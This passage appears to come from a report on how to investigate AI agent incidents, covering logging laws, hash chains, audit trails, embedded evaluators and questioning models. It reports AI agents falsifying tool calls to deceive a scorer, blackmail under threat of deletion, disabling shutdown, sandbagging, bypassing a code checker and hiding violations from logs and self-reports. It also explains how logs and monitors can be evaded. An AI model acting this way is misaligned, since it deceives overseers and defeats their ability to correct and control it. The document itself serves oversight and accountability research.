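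Despite the scandal, the presumption still applied at the start of 2026. The Ministry of Justice had asked for evidence in January 2025 on whether to change it for criminal cases, but no new rule had taken effect. The ministry was mainly concerned with evidence that software generates, such as an accounting balance, rather than material that a device merely records, such as a text message or a photograph. An AI transcript would be hard to place in either category, because the scaffold records tool calls and results while the model generates much of the text.

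English civil courts can also hold gaps in the evidence against the party responsible for them. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a shipping company had failed in its duty to measure noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that judges should assess the claimant's evidence about the noise generously and the company's critically. A court might treat a developer's missing logs the same way, but the argument would be strongest if the developer had a legal duty to keep them.

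A customer of an AI company could easily end up in a subpostmaster's position. Suppose the developer's log records that the bakery's owner approved the old phone number, and the owner denies it. If a court presumes the log is correct, the owner needs evidence of a fault in the logging software, but the developer holds the error reports.

### Error, bad faith and reasons to withhold

Horizon involved both honest mistakes and conduct that is hard to explain innocently. The bugs were accidental, but in August 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office recorded that he had been told of an instruction to shred the minutes of a meeting about Horizon's problems.

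No comparable evidence has emerged from the AI incidents of 2026, and much of what went wrong looks like ordinary error. Anthropic announced the incident that its first search had missed. OpenAI ran a test that confirmed its outside investigators' doubts about the data, then gave them more data. OpenAI's failure to notice the attack on Hugging Face was embarrassing. The delay over the wiki is the least clear case, because the company and its unnamed employees contradict each other.

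A developer's public account of an incident can be biased even if its staff act in good faith. They may believe that the incident is minor, search the logs they expect to be relevant, and remove details they consider unimportant. If each of these judgements slightly favours the company, the public account will too.

Developers also have good reasons to stay closely involved. They understand their own systems, and Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the data had been assembled. Raw transcripts can contain stolen passwords, working attack methods and the names of victims, and transcripts of ordinary use contain customers' private conversations. Preparing data for outsiders also takes staff away from containing an incident that may still be under way.

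These are strong reasons not to publish every log, but weaker reasons to restrict investigators who have agreed to confidentiality. They do not justify preventing those investigators from asking whether an incident was part of a pattern.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed more than they had to. Platformer points out that nobody required OpenAI to publish so much detail about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also let outsiders read over a thousand unredacted transcripts. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could check and extend its analysis.

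Voluntary disclosure makes companies hard to compare because those that search harder find more, as in Sackett's "exposure suspicion bias". Anthropic reported four serious incidents after searching 481 million transcripts. A company that had searched none of its own could truthfully say it knew of no incidents, and customers or regulators who compared only the two counts would favour the company that had not looked.

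## Can outsiders get logs they can check?

A law could remove that advantage by making every developer keep logs and report what they show. By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws that require some of this, though only some of the provisions had taken effect.

### The European duty to log

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses logs most directly. Article 12 requires "high-risk" AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system operates, but the article sets out what they must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

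Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A national authority can demand access to the logs if it gives its reasons. Neither article entitles an injured customer to a copy.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems intended for public authorities that are already on the market by then must comply by August 2030. Other systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so some private systems may never have to keep a log.

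Article 73 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. Until it tells the authorities, the supplier may not change the system in ways that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The postponement does not mention Article 73, but the article has little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

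Even if the logging rules had been fully in force, they would almost certainly not have covered the AI incidents of 2026. Whether a stand-alone system is high-risk depends on its use, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Those examples don't include hacking exercises or correcting a bakery's opening hours. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and most of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model.

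A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, however the model is used. The code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the attack on Hugging Face probably counts as one. But the report is the developer's own account, and the developer does not have to attach the log.

The 2026 regulation also gives the European Commission's AI Office stronger powers over certain systems it supervises directly. Its inspectors can enter a company's premises, copy records and seal them. The office can enforce an inspection with penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can also order a company to retain data, though such an order can't recover data the company has already deleted. No outside investigator had comparable powers in the 2026 incidents.

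### American laws on reporting and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report gives the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. The law does not require developers to log what their models do or to hand over a transcript. It does require a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the full text for five years.

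Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds of event that qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

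The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

None of the 2026 break-ins is known to have killed or injured anyone, so only the clause about deception could plausibly apply. In the UK test, Mythos 5 deceived a software project's maintainer, not Mythos 5's own developer. The agents in the Hugging Face attack come closer to meeting the clause, because some falsified tool calls to try to deceive OpenAI's scorer, and the exercise was designed to test hacking rather than deception. The deception would also have to be shown to have materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which OpenAI would be the first to judge, using its own logs.

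New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not cover the 2026 incidents. Its final version adopts California's definition and would have had the same gaps. An earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Those audits begin in 2028. An auditor might discover that a company keeps poor logs, but an annual audit can come long after an incident. If the company deletes transcripts after 30 days, the relevant one could be gone by then.

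| Law | When it applies | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs if an authority demands them, and incident reports |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

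Companies can only report incidents they know about. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also point out that the AI industry has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, which other high-risk industries study routinely. A company that reports only actual harm will leave out many cases that could have warned others.

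### Standards for logging

Laws like the AI Act leave much of the technical detail to standards bodies. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations manage AI, calls for event logs at least while a system is in use. Companies adopt it voluntarily and have wide discretion over what they log. ISO/IEC 24970, which is specifically about logging by AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. In July 2026 the EU cited delays in preparing standards for the AI Act as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

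Without an agreed standard, one company's log may have a time for every tool call while another's, like the OpenAI transcripts from July, has no times at all. Sidhu and colleagues call the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap, and propose monitoring guidelines and an incident report template.

### A hash chain by hand

If a developer hands over a log, an outsider needs to know whether anyone has altered it. A common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing the data almost always changes the code. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash.

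Real hash functions are too laborious to work out by hand, but a toy version follows the same principle. Give each letter its position in the alphabet, from A = 1 to Z = 26, and add up the letters in an entry to get its value, *v*. Then:

new hash = last two digits of (3 × previous hash + *v*)

With a starting hash of 20, part of the log from the bakery's agent might look like this:

| Entry | Value | Calculation | Hash |
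|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN FORM | 102 | 3 × 20 + 102 = 162 | 62 |
| OLD NUMBER | 104 | 3 × 62 + 104 = 290 | 90 |
| SUBMIT | 84 | 3 × 90 + 84 = 354 | 54 |

Suppose customers complain about the phone number, and somebody changes the middle entry to NEW NUMBER, which has a value of 115. An auditor who recalculates its hash gets 3 × 62 + 115 = 301, or 01, but the log has 90. If the editor also changes the 90 to 01, the next entry no longer matches, because 3 × 1 + 84 is 87 and the log has 54. If the editor changes the 54 to 87 too, the chain is consistent again. Only somebody who knew that the chain used to end in 54 could detect the change.

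Now suppose the software wrote NEW NUMBER in the first place, even though the agent had submitted the old one, and nobody edited the log afterward. The hashes are 62, 01 and 87, and the log passes every check. If the software never recorded the middle step, the hashes are 62 and 70, because 3 × 62 + 84 = 270, and the log passes again. A hash chain can expose only changes made after the software writes an entry. It would have protected the false "SPOOFTEST" result in OpenAI's transcripts just as well as a true one.

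The toy version is easy to cheat because any other entry with a value of 104 has the same hash as OLD NUMBER. Real systems often use SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or about 10⁷⁷. Nobody has published a practical way to find two entries with the same SHA-256 hash.

### Copies and records outside the developer's control

A developer can rewrite its log and recalculate the whole chain, so an outside party needs to hold the latest hash. The developer could send it every hour to a regulator or a timestamping service. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a day's hashes would total 768 bytes and reveal almost nothing about the log's contents. The developer could still rewrite anything added since the last hash it sent, which is a reason to send hashes often.

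One doubt in the Hugging Face investigation was whether agents had changed old messages on their board before OpenAI copied it. If an outside party had held a hash of the board from 13 July, the investigators could have checked.

Outside hashes also let an auditor make spot checks. The developer would send a separate hash for each transcript when the run ended. Later, the auditor would pick hashes at random and ask for the matching transcripts. The developer could not substitute an edited transcript. It also could not choose which transcripts to show, as OpenAI largely did in the Hugging Face investigation. If a share *f* of the transcripts is missing or altered, a random sample of *n* will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 3% missing or altered, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of revealing the problem.

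To find entries that were false or missing from the start, investigators need a second record, made by a system that neither the agent nor its logging software controls. For example, a network gateway can record the requests that leave an agent's computer. Suppose the scaffold's log lists 800 requests and the gateway's lists 900, and 750 appear in both, making 950 different requests in all. If each system misses requests independently of the other, the estimated total is 800 × 900 ÷ 750, or 960, so about ten requests appear in neither log. Epidemiologists use this calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease two registers both missed.

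The estimate is too low if the same cause hides requests from both systems, for example when an agent deliberately uses a channel that neither covers. An investigator would probably start with the 150 requests that appear only in the gateway's log, since those show where the scaffold's log is incomplete.

The second system is useful only if agents cannot tamper with it too. METR's *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (October 2026) argues that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

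### A full audit trail

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, combine several of these safeguards in one design. In one of their examples, a hospital's patient safety team notices a cluster of late follow-ups to abnormal test results. Doctors had used an AI assistant to draft many of the notes in these cases. The team needs to know which version of the assistant was running, which templates it used, who approved them, and how often doctors accepted its drafts with few changes. In many organisations, that information is scattered across email threads, configuration files and suppliers' documents.

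The proposed audit trail has three layers:

1. **Capture.** Small pieces of software called emitters create an entry when something happens in training, testing, deployment or use. People also add entries. For example, a manager who approves a new version, or waives a safety requirement, records the reason and any conditions.
2. **Store.** Each entry joins a hash chain that begins with the fixed value "GENESIS". Organisations can sign their entries cryptographically and strengthen the chain with outside timestamps.
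3. **Use.** An auditor selects the entries about a particular model, dataset or deployment and puts them in order. A verifier recalculates the chain and reports the first entry that does not match.

The developer and the hospital may not want to share their full logs. Each can instead publish a signed reference to an entry, along with a few non-sensitive details, or a neutral organisation can run a ledger that combines entries from both.

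Digital signatures would have helped in the Horizon cases, where Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions that looked like a subpostmaster's own. If each subpostmaster had held the only key for signing their branch's transactions, any that Fujitsu's staff inserted would have lacked a valid signature.

Recalculating the chain reveals entries missing from the middle of a log, but if somebody removes the last ten entries, the remaining ones still match. Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculation can also show that nobody has cut the log short, but for that the auditor has to know the latest hash or the correct number of entries from another source.

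The researchers built a small Python prototype. When a deployed model answers a request, the prototype records the time taken and hashes of the request and the response, with an optional short preview. If the hospital has kept the full exchange, an investigator can use the hashes to confirm that the text is unchanged, but the hashes can't replace a missing copy. Hashes of short or predictable text need extra protection, because someone could hash every possible phone number until one matched. The prototype shows that developers can add an audit trail with few changes to their existing code, but whoever adopts it has to add encryption and access controls.

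This design is better suited to tracking changes in a system than to explaining what an agent did in one run. It could have helped investigate the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI suspected that a combination of training changes had caused the flattery. Someone investigating the bakery's agent would still need the transcript. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their audit trail can establish the order of events, but not whether one event caused another.

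### Checking which model produced an output

A log may also list the wrong model. The company behind the bakery's agent might buy access through a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Investigators who then questioned or reran the model listed in the log would be studying the wrong one.

The simplest check is to send a service many prompts and compare its answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared 31 commercial services offering Meta models with the models' original weights, and found that eleven gave measurably different answers. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77% across various alterations. But this method tests what a service is running now, so it can't show which model wrote a log entry last month.

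An investigator with a copy of the model can check an old entry by running the recorded prompt again. Models choose their words partly at random, so the log needs to include the random seed, a number that determines those choices. Even then, small differences between computers can change a few words. *DiFR* (2025) measures how far the recorded output departs from what the trusted copy would produce. With 300 tokens of output, this method could distinguish a model from a heavily compressed version almost perfectly. The check takes fairly little computation, but outsiders rarely have a copy of a commercial model's weights.

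A cryptographic proof could let outsiders check a log without having the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces a prototype called FlashProve. The provider publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one model without revealing the weights. The provider can then attach a proof to each response showing that the committed model produced that response. If the cryptography and the software are sound, the chance that a false proof will pass is negligible.

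The main obstacle is cost. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead of proving a run at 70 to 95 times. On that basis, a run that normally costs $10 in computing would cost roughly $700 to $950 to prove. Few companies would pay that for every run, but a provider that had kept the necessary data could in principle prove only the steps in dispute.

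A valid proof would show what the model wrote in response to a given input, but not whether the input was true. It could confirm that the model in the falsified tool call received the result "SPOOFTEST", without showing that any command had printed it.

### Researchers inside the companies

Most of these checks need the developer's cooperation, and someone has to interpret the results. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that outside researchers would work inside their companies.

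Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company wanted to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of outside evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR publishes its own risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

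Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

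METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that material. Its report lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. That is harder to accept because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In an incident report, similar redactions could leave readers with a conclusion about a model's motives but none of the reasoning or tool calls used to reach that conclusion.

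On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, or the systems that control them. Apollo will examine training, tests and internal use, and ask whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt. Apollo considers it essential to have the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly.

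Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in more detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can read models' full reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and keeps editorial control of its report.

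| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models are excluded |

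The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for incidents like the Hugging Face attack, where nearly all the agents ran on an unreleased model. Transluce could study such a model but could not publish what it found. In September, Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

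Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge, but he welcomes the pilots and considers the assessors credible. He points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this.

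Access does not guarantee a good investigation. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reports. These arrangements to assess models and safeguards are also voluntary, so they do not give anyone a standing right to logs from future incidents.

### Privacy and security

Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging users' data creates privacy risks even when companies replace names with codes or combine people's data, because attackers may still be able to identify individuals. This is a strong objection to collecting everyone's conversations in one place, but a much weaker one to keeping transcripts of the tests and training runs in which many of the 2026 incidents began, since those mostly contain no customer conversations. A law could require developers to keep these transcripts for years with little risk to customers'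 privacy.

For ordinary use, the customer could keep the transcript and an outside party could keep only its hash. In a dispute, a customer such as the bakery's owner could give investigators the transcript, and they could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered it. This would not help if the owner had deleted the transcript or refused to share it.

Every outside copy also gives attackers another target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Investigators can reduce this risk by reading transcripts at the developer's offices, but then they cannot recheck anything after they leave, as happened with one episode in the Hugging Face report. A reasonable compromise is to store only the hashes outside and leave the transcripts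 with the developer, provided investigators can return to recheck them.

Anthropic also says it keeps information private because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Neither reason prevents a developer from showing a transcript to a regulator that has to protect confidential information. Under Transluce's agreement, the complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is meant to be independent of OpenAI's management, but it is part of the organisation being assessed.

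## What does questioning the model add once the logs are available?

A model has no memory of an earlier run, so an investigator has to give it the transcript to question it usefully. Since that transcript already shows most of what the model did, questions are most useful for what the transcript leaves open, mainly why the model acted as it did and whether it would do so again.

METR, Anthropic and AISI all used models' self-reports when they investigated the incidents of 2026. The best arguments against using self-reports come from the problems these investigators had with them.

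### Reasons to leave self-reports out

An agent can write a false sentence with almost no effort, but falsifying a tool call is harder. The OpenAI agents that falsified tool calls had to experiment first, and their preparations stayed visible in the transcripts. A deceptive agent therefore has to do more to mislead an investigator who relies only on actions and results.

Models' answers also depend on how the investigator asks. When Anthropic interrupted saved runs to ask "What's going on?", models often answered differently than they did to "Are you connected to the real internet?" Even a promise of privacy changed Mythos 5's answers. Investigators can detect this problem by asking several versions of a question, but they may then be tempted to pick the answer that fits their existing theory.

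The model's account can also persuade whoever reads it, as happened with Anthropic's monitor and METR's AI readers. People can't avoid this risk by reading everything themselves, because the Hugging Face transcripts alone were about as long as 10,000 novels, according to Semafor.

A motive can also appear plainly in the reasoning and have little to do with the action. In some tests, models that face deletion blackmail a person. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate models' motives, cites work by Macar and colleagues in which sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on the rate of blackmail. Hopman and colleagues found a bigger cause in the prompt, which instructed the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When they deleted that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail fell from 86%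 to 18%. Someone who read only the reasoning could easily have blamed self-preservation and not examined the prompt.

### Reasons to keep them

These are good reasons not to accept a self-report as a finding, but an investigator still needs ideas about what to test. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. The deletion looks the same in the log whether the agent was trying to make a program run faster or to escape monitoring. A filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them might be enough in the first case, but an agent that meant to escape monitoring would probably find a way around it.

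*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful action a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if it knowingly violated the user's intent. Many motives could explain the same action, including some that would not occur to a person, so the essay treats written reasoning as a source of hypotheses, which researchers test by changing the situation. The essay argues that even if a monitor could use the reasoning to answer every yes-or-no question about an agent correctly, an investigator would still have to know which questions to ask.

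The essay's main example is a small act of corner-cutting. Researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic error checker to a software library and save the change. The library already contained many errors, so the checker blocked the save. Kimi's instructions did not allow it to bypass the checker, but it did so in 13% of runs instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

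The researchers tested that explanation in three ways:

1. If Kimi was avoiding work, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix. The rate fell smoothly as they removed errors.
2. If Kimi had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes say that the errors ought to stay. When they described the situation in the third person and asked what to do, it never said so.
3. If Kimi knew that the user would object, it might try to hide what it had done. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, but it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating.

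They concluded that the laziness was real and found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They warned that they could easily be wrong, because Kimi might have suspected a test or found the choice of review confusing. The reasoning suggested the explanation, and asking the model a question then helped rule out an alternative, but neither would have been convincing without the change in behaviour.

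Other cases in the essay show why alternative explanations matter. Some models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, despite instructions not to. This looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour disappeared when Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear to the models that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a test after reading that a high score would affect its deployment, and in its reasoning it often treated that information as an instruction to score badly. The essay lists ten such cases to show that innocent explanations exist, so they can't be used to estimate how often those explanations are right.

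UK AISI uses a similar method on a larger scale. Its researchers systematically vary features of a model's environment and measure how often the model does something unsanctioned. If clearer instructions stop the behaviour, unclear instructions are a reasonable explanation for it.

Questioning can also draw out things a model did not volunteer. Unlike Mythos 5, the research model in Anthropic's July incidents acknowledged its biased reasoning when questioned. Models often agree with criticism, so the admission alone proves little, but an investigator could have used it to decide where to look.

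Some people investigating an incident have only the model's self-report. Ezell and colleagues point out that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's reasoning and browser history. A deployer that saved only the agent's closing summaries is hardly better off, though it can still make some use of them if it knows how often such summaries are wrong.

### METR's questions

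On 28 July 2026, METR published a framework for outside investigations of agents that act against people's intentions. It covers the questions to answer, the access investigators may need, and how they should share their results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly.

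Some of METR's questions concern the extent and character of the behaviour:

- Which models were involved, in what conditions, and with which safeguards?
- How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident?
- Did the agent take active steps to deceive people?
- Did different copies of the model collude?
- Would the agent have done something worse in other circumstances?

The rest concern its cause:

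- Did particular reinforcement learning runs reinforce the behaviour?
- Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned fixes reliably deal with the cause?

Investigators can answer much of the first list from complete transcripts, but transcripts don't show what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. METR therefore wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Running the model also lets them ask it follow-up questions.

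METR also wants staff interviews, and Anthropic's July incidents show why they are needed. Only the people who set up the exercise could explain the misunderstanding with Irregular that left the internet connection open. Neither Mythos 5's answers nor its tool calls could have revealed it.

To look for causes in training, investigators would run an AI classifier over the training data and count how often similar behaviour had occurred there. For an even more thorough investigation, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. This is the closest investigators can get to an experiment on how training shaped the model, but it requires retraining a model.

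METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Its investigation at OpenAI was much narrower than a full one. Wijk and colleagues did not have access to the main model, so they could not test what the agents had written about their motives.

Anthropic could run its own models, so it could test whether the behaviour would recur. It rebuilt the main features of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, with no solution inside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Whether they would do the same to a real target depends partly on whether they meant what they wrote, so counting actions does not entirely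 remove the need to interpret self-reports.

### Recorders and pilots

An airliner's flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed and altitude, and its cockpit voice recorder stores what the crew said. Air-accident investigators have long interviewed surviving pilots as well, because the recordings don't always explain the pilots' decisions.

In January 2009, a US Airways jet struck a flock of geese after leaving LaGuardia and lost thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River. In interviews, he told the National Transportation Safety Board that he had kept the speed safely above the lowest recommended for the approach. On this point, the board had no reason to prefer his memory to the flight data recorder, which showed that the plane was 15 to 19 knots below that speed for the last 200 feet of the descent.

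The recorder could not show whether Sullenberger should have turned back. He explained that turning towards LaGuardia would have left him no other option if the aircraft fell short. In the board's simulator tests, pilots who immediately turned towards an airport landed successfully in 8 of 15 valid runs. When one pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow time to recognise the problem and decide, the attempt failed. The board supported Sullenberger's decision not to turn back.

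The flight recorder corresponds closely to a transcript, the interview to a follow-up question, and the simulator to a rerun. But Sullenberger's memory was a separate source, formed in the cockpit. When a model answers questions after an incident, it reads the same transcript as the investigator, so an answer that agrees with the transcript doesn't independently confirm it. The model may add something from its activations, but experiments on introspection suggest that its access to them is limited and unreliable.

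Investigators of AI incidents have an advantage over the board in reruns, because they can put the same model back into the same situation thousands of times. The board had to use other pilots, who knew in advance that the engines would fail.

The board is also more independent than METR was at OpenAI. Airlines and manufacturers can help it collect facts, but it decides the probable cause and writes the report itself.

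An AI investigation might divide the work like this:

| Question | Best source | Best check |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Tool calls and their results | Records on systems that the agent could not alter |
| In what order? | The time saved with each log entry | Another organisation's times for the same events |
| What instructions did the model have? | The full text sent to it, including the system prompt | The developer's and deployer's separate copies |
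| Why did it act? | Its reasoning and follow-up answers, treated as hypotheses | Reruns that change one suspected cause at a time |
| Would it do so again? | Many reruns in similar situations | Logs of ordinary use |

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists a saved transcript and snapshots of the agent's files as the minimum for a rerun. If the agent used a live website that has since changed, these may not be enough, and another model may have to imitate the site's replies.

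### Estimating what the agent leaves out

Reading every log can cost too much, and some customers keep none. When epidemiologists have records for only some of the people in a study, they can check a random sample of reports against records and use the results to correct everyone else's reports. Investigators can do the same with agents, checking a random sample of their accounts against logs and using the results to correct the rest.

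Suppose a company runs an agent 2,000 times and tells it to report at the end of each run whether it broke a rule. The agent reports a violation in 40 runs, and the logs confirm 36 of them. If the company checked no other logs, it might conclude that the agent's reports were reliable, because 90% of the violations it reported were real.

To find out what the agent leaves out, the company also has to check some of the 1,960 runs in which the agent reported nothing. It reads the logs of a random 200 and finds four violations, or 2%. If the rate is the same across all 1,960, they contain about 39 unreported violations. Adding the 36 confirmed ones gives a total of about 75, so the agent reported only about 48% of its violations.

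In general, if the agent reports *R* violations in *N* runs, the logs confirm *a* of them, and a sample of *n* of the other runs contains *m* violations, the estimated sensitivity is

*a* ÷ (*a* + (*N* − *R*) × *m*/*n*)

The 48% estimate is based on only four runs with violations. With three in the sample, it would have been 55%, and with five, 42%. The 95% confidence interval for four in 200 is about 0.5% to 5%, or 11 to 99 unreported violations, so the agent may have reported anywhere from 27% to 77% of its violations. Even if the sample had contained none, there could still have been nearly 30 among the 1,960.

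Reading more of the suspicious logs is more efficient than drawing a larger sample, which would help but would mostly add logs with nothing of interest. Suppose a simple filter picks out 160 of the 1,960 runs, and the company reads all of them and finds 30 violations. It then reads a random 200 of the remaining 1,800 and finds one, which implies nine in that group. The estimate is again 39 unreported violations, but the company has now counted 30 of them instead of inferring them, and the interval for sensitivity narrows to between 31% and 54%. This requires reading 360 logs instead of 200. The company can't skip the random sample, since it is the only check on what the filter misses.

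All of these figures treat the logs as correct. Suppose instead that the agent's 40 reports were all true and the logs missed four of those violations, recording 90% of them. If the logs also recorded 90% of the violations the agent didn't report, there were about 43 of those instead of 39. The agent then reported 40 of 83, which is still 48%, because the logs missed the same proportion of both groups.

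The log's omissions do not cancel out if the agent hides the same violations from both its report and the log. If the logs recorded 90% of the reported violations but only half of the unreported ones, there would be about 78 unreported violations, and the agent's sensitivity would fall to 34%. The company could not detect this by sampling more of the same logs. It would need a record from a system the agent could not alter.

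Mistakes in reading the logs can push the estimate the other way. If an AI reader wrongly found a violation in 1% of clean runs, about two of the four violations found in the original sample would be false, and the estimate would rise to about 65%. A person can easily check for this by reading the four transcripts.

The company can now correct the number of violations the agent reports in runs that have no logs. Suppose the agent completes another 2,000 runs for customers who keep no logs, and reports 60 violations. With a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 99.8%, the formula that Vestergaard and colleagues used for night shifts gives an estimate of about 117 violations. Uncertainty about the sensitivity alone puts the estimate between about 73 and 210.

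Based on the same sample, if the agent reports a violation in an unlogged run, there is about a 90% chance that one took place. If it reports nothing, the chance falls only from about 4% to 2%.

These corrections assume that the agent reports violations equally often with and without a log. But a bank that refuses logging may give the agent different work from a bakery that allows it, and the agent may be less candid when told that nobody is keeping a record. The company could test for this change in candor by telling the agent in a random half of logged runs that no log exists, then comparing how many violations it reports in each half.
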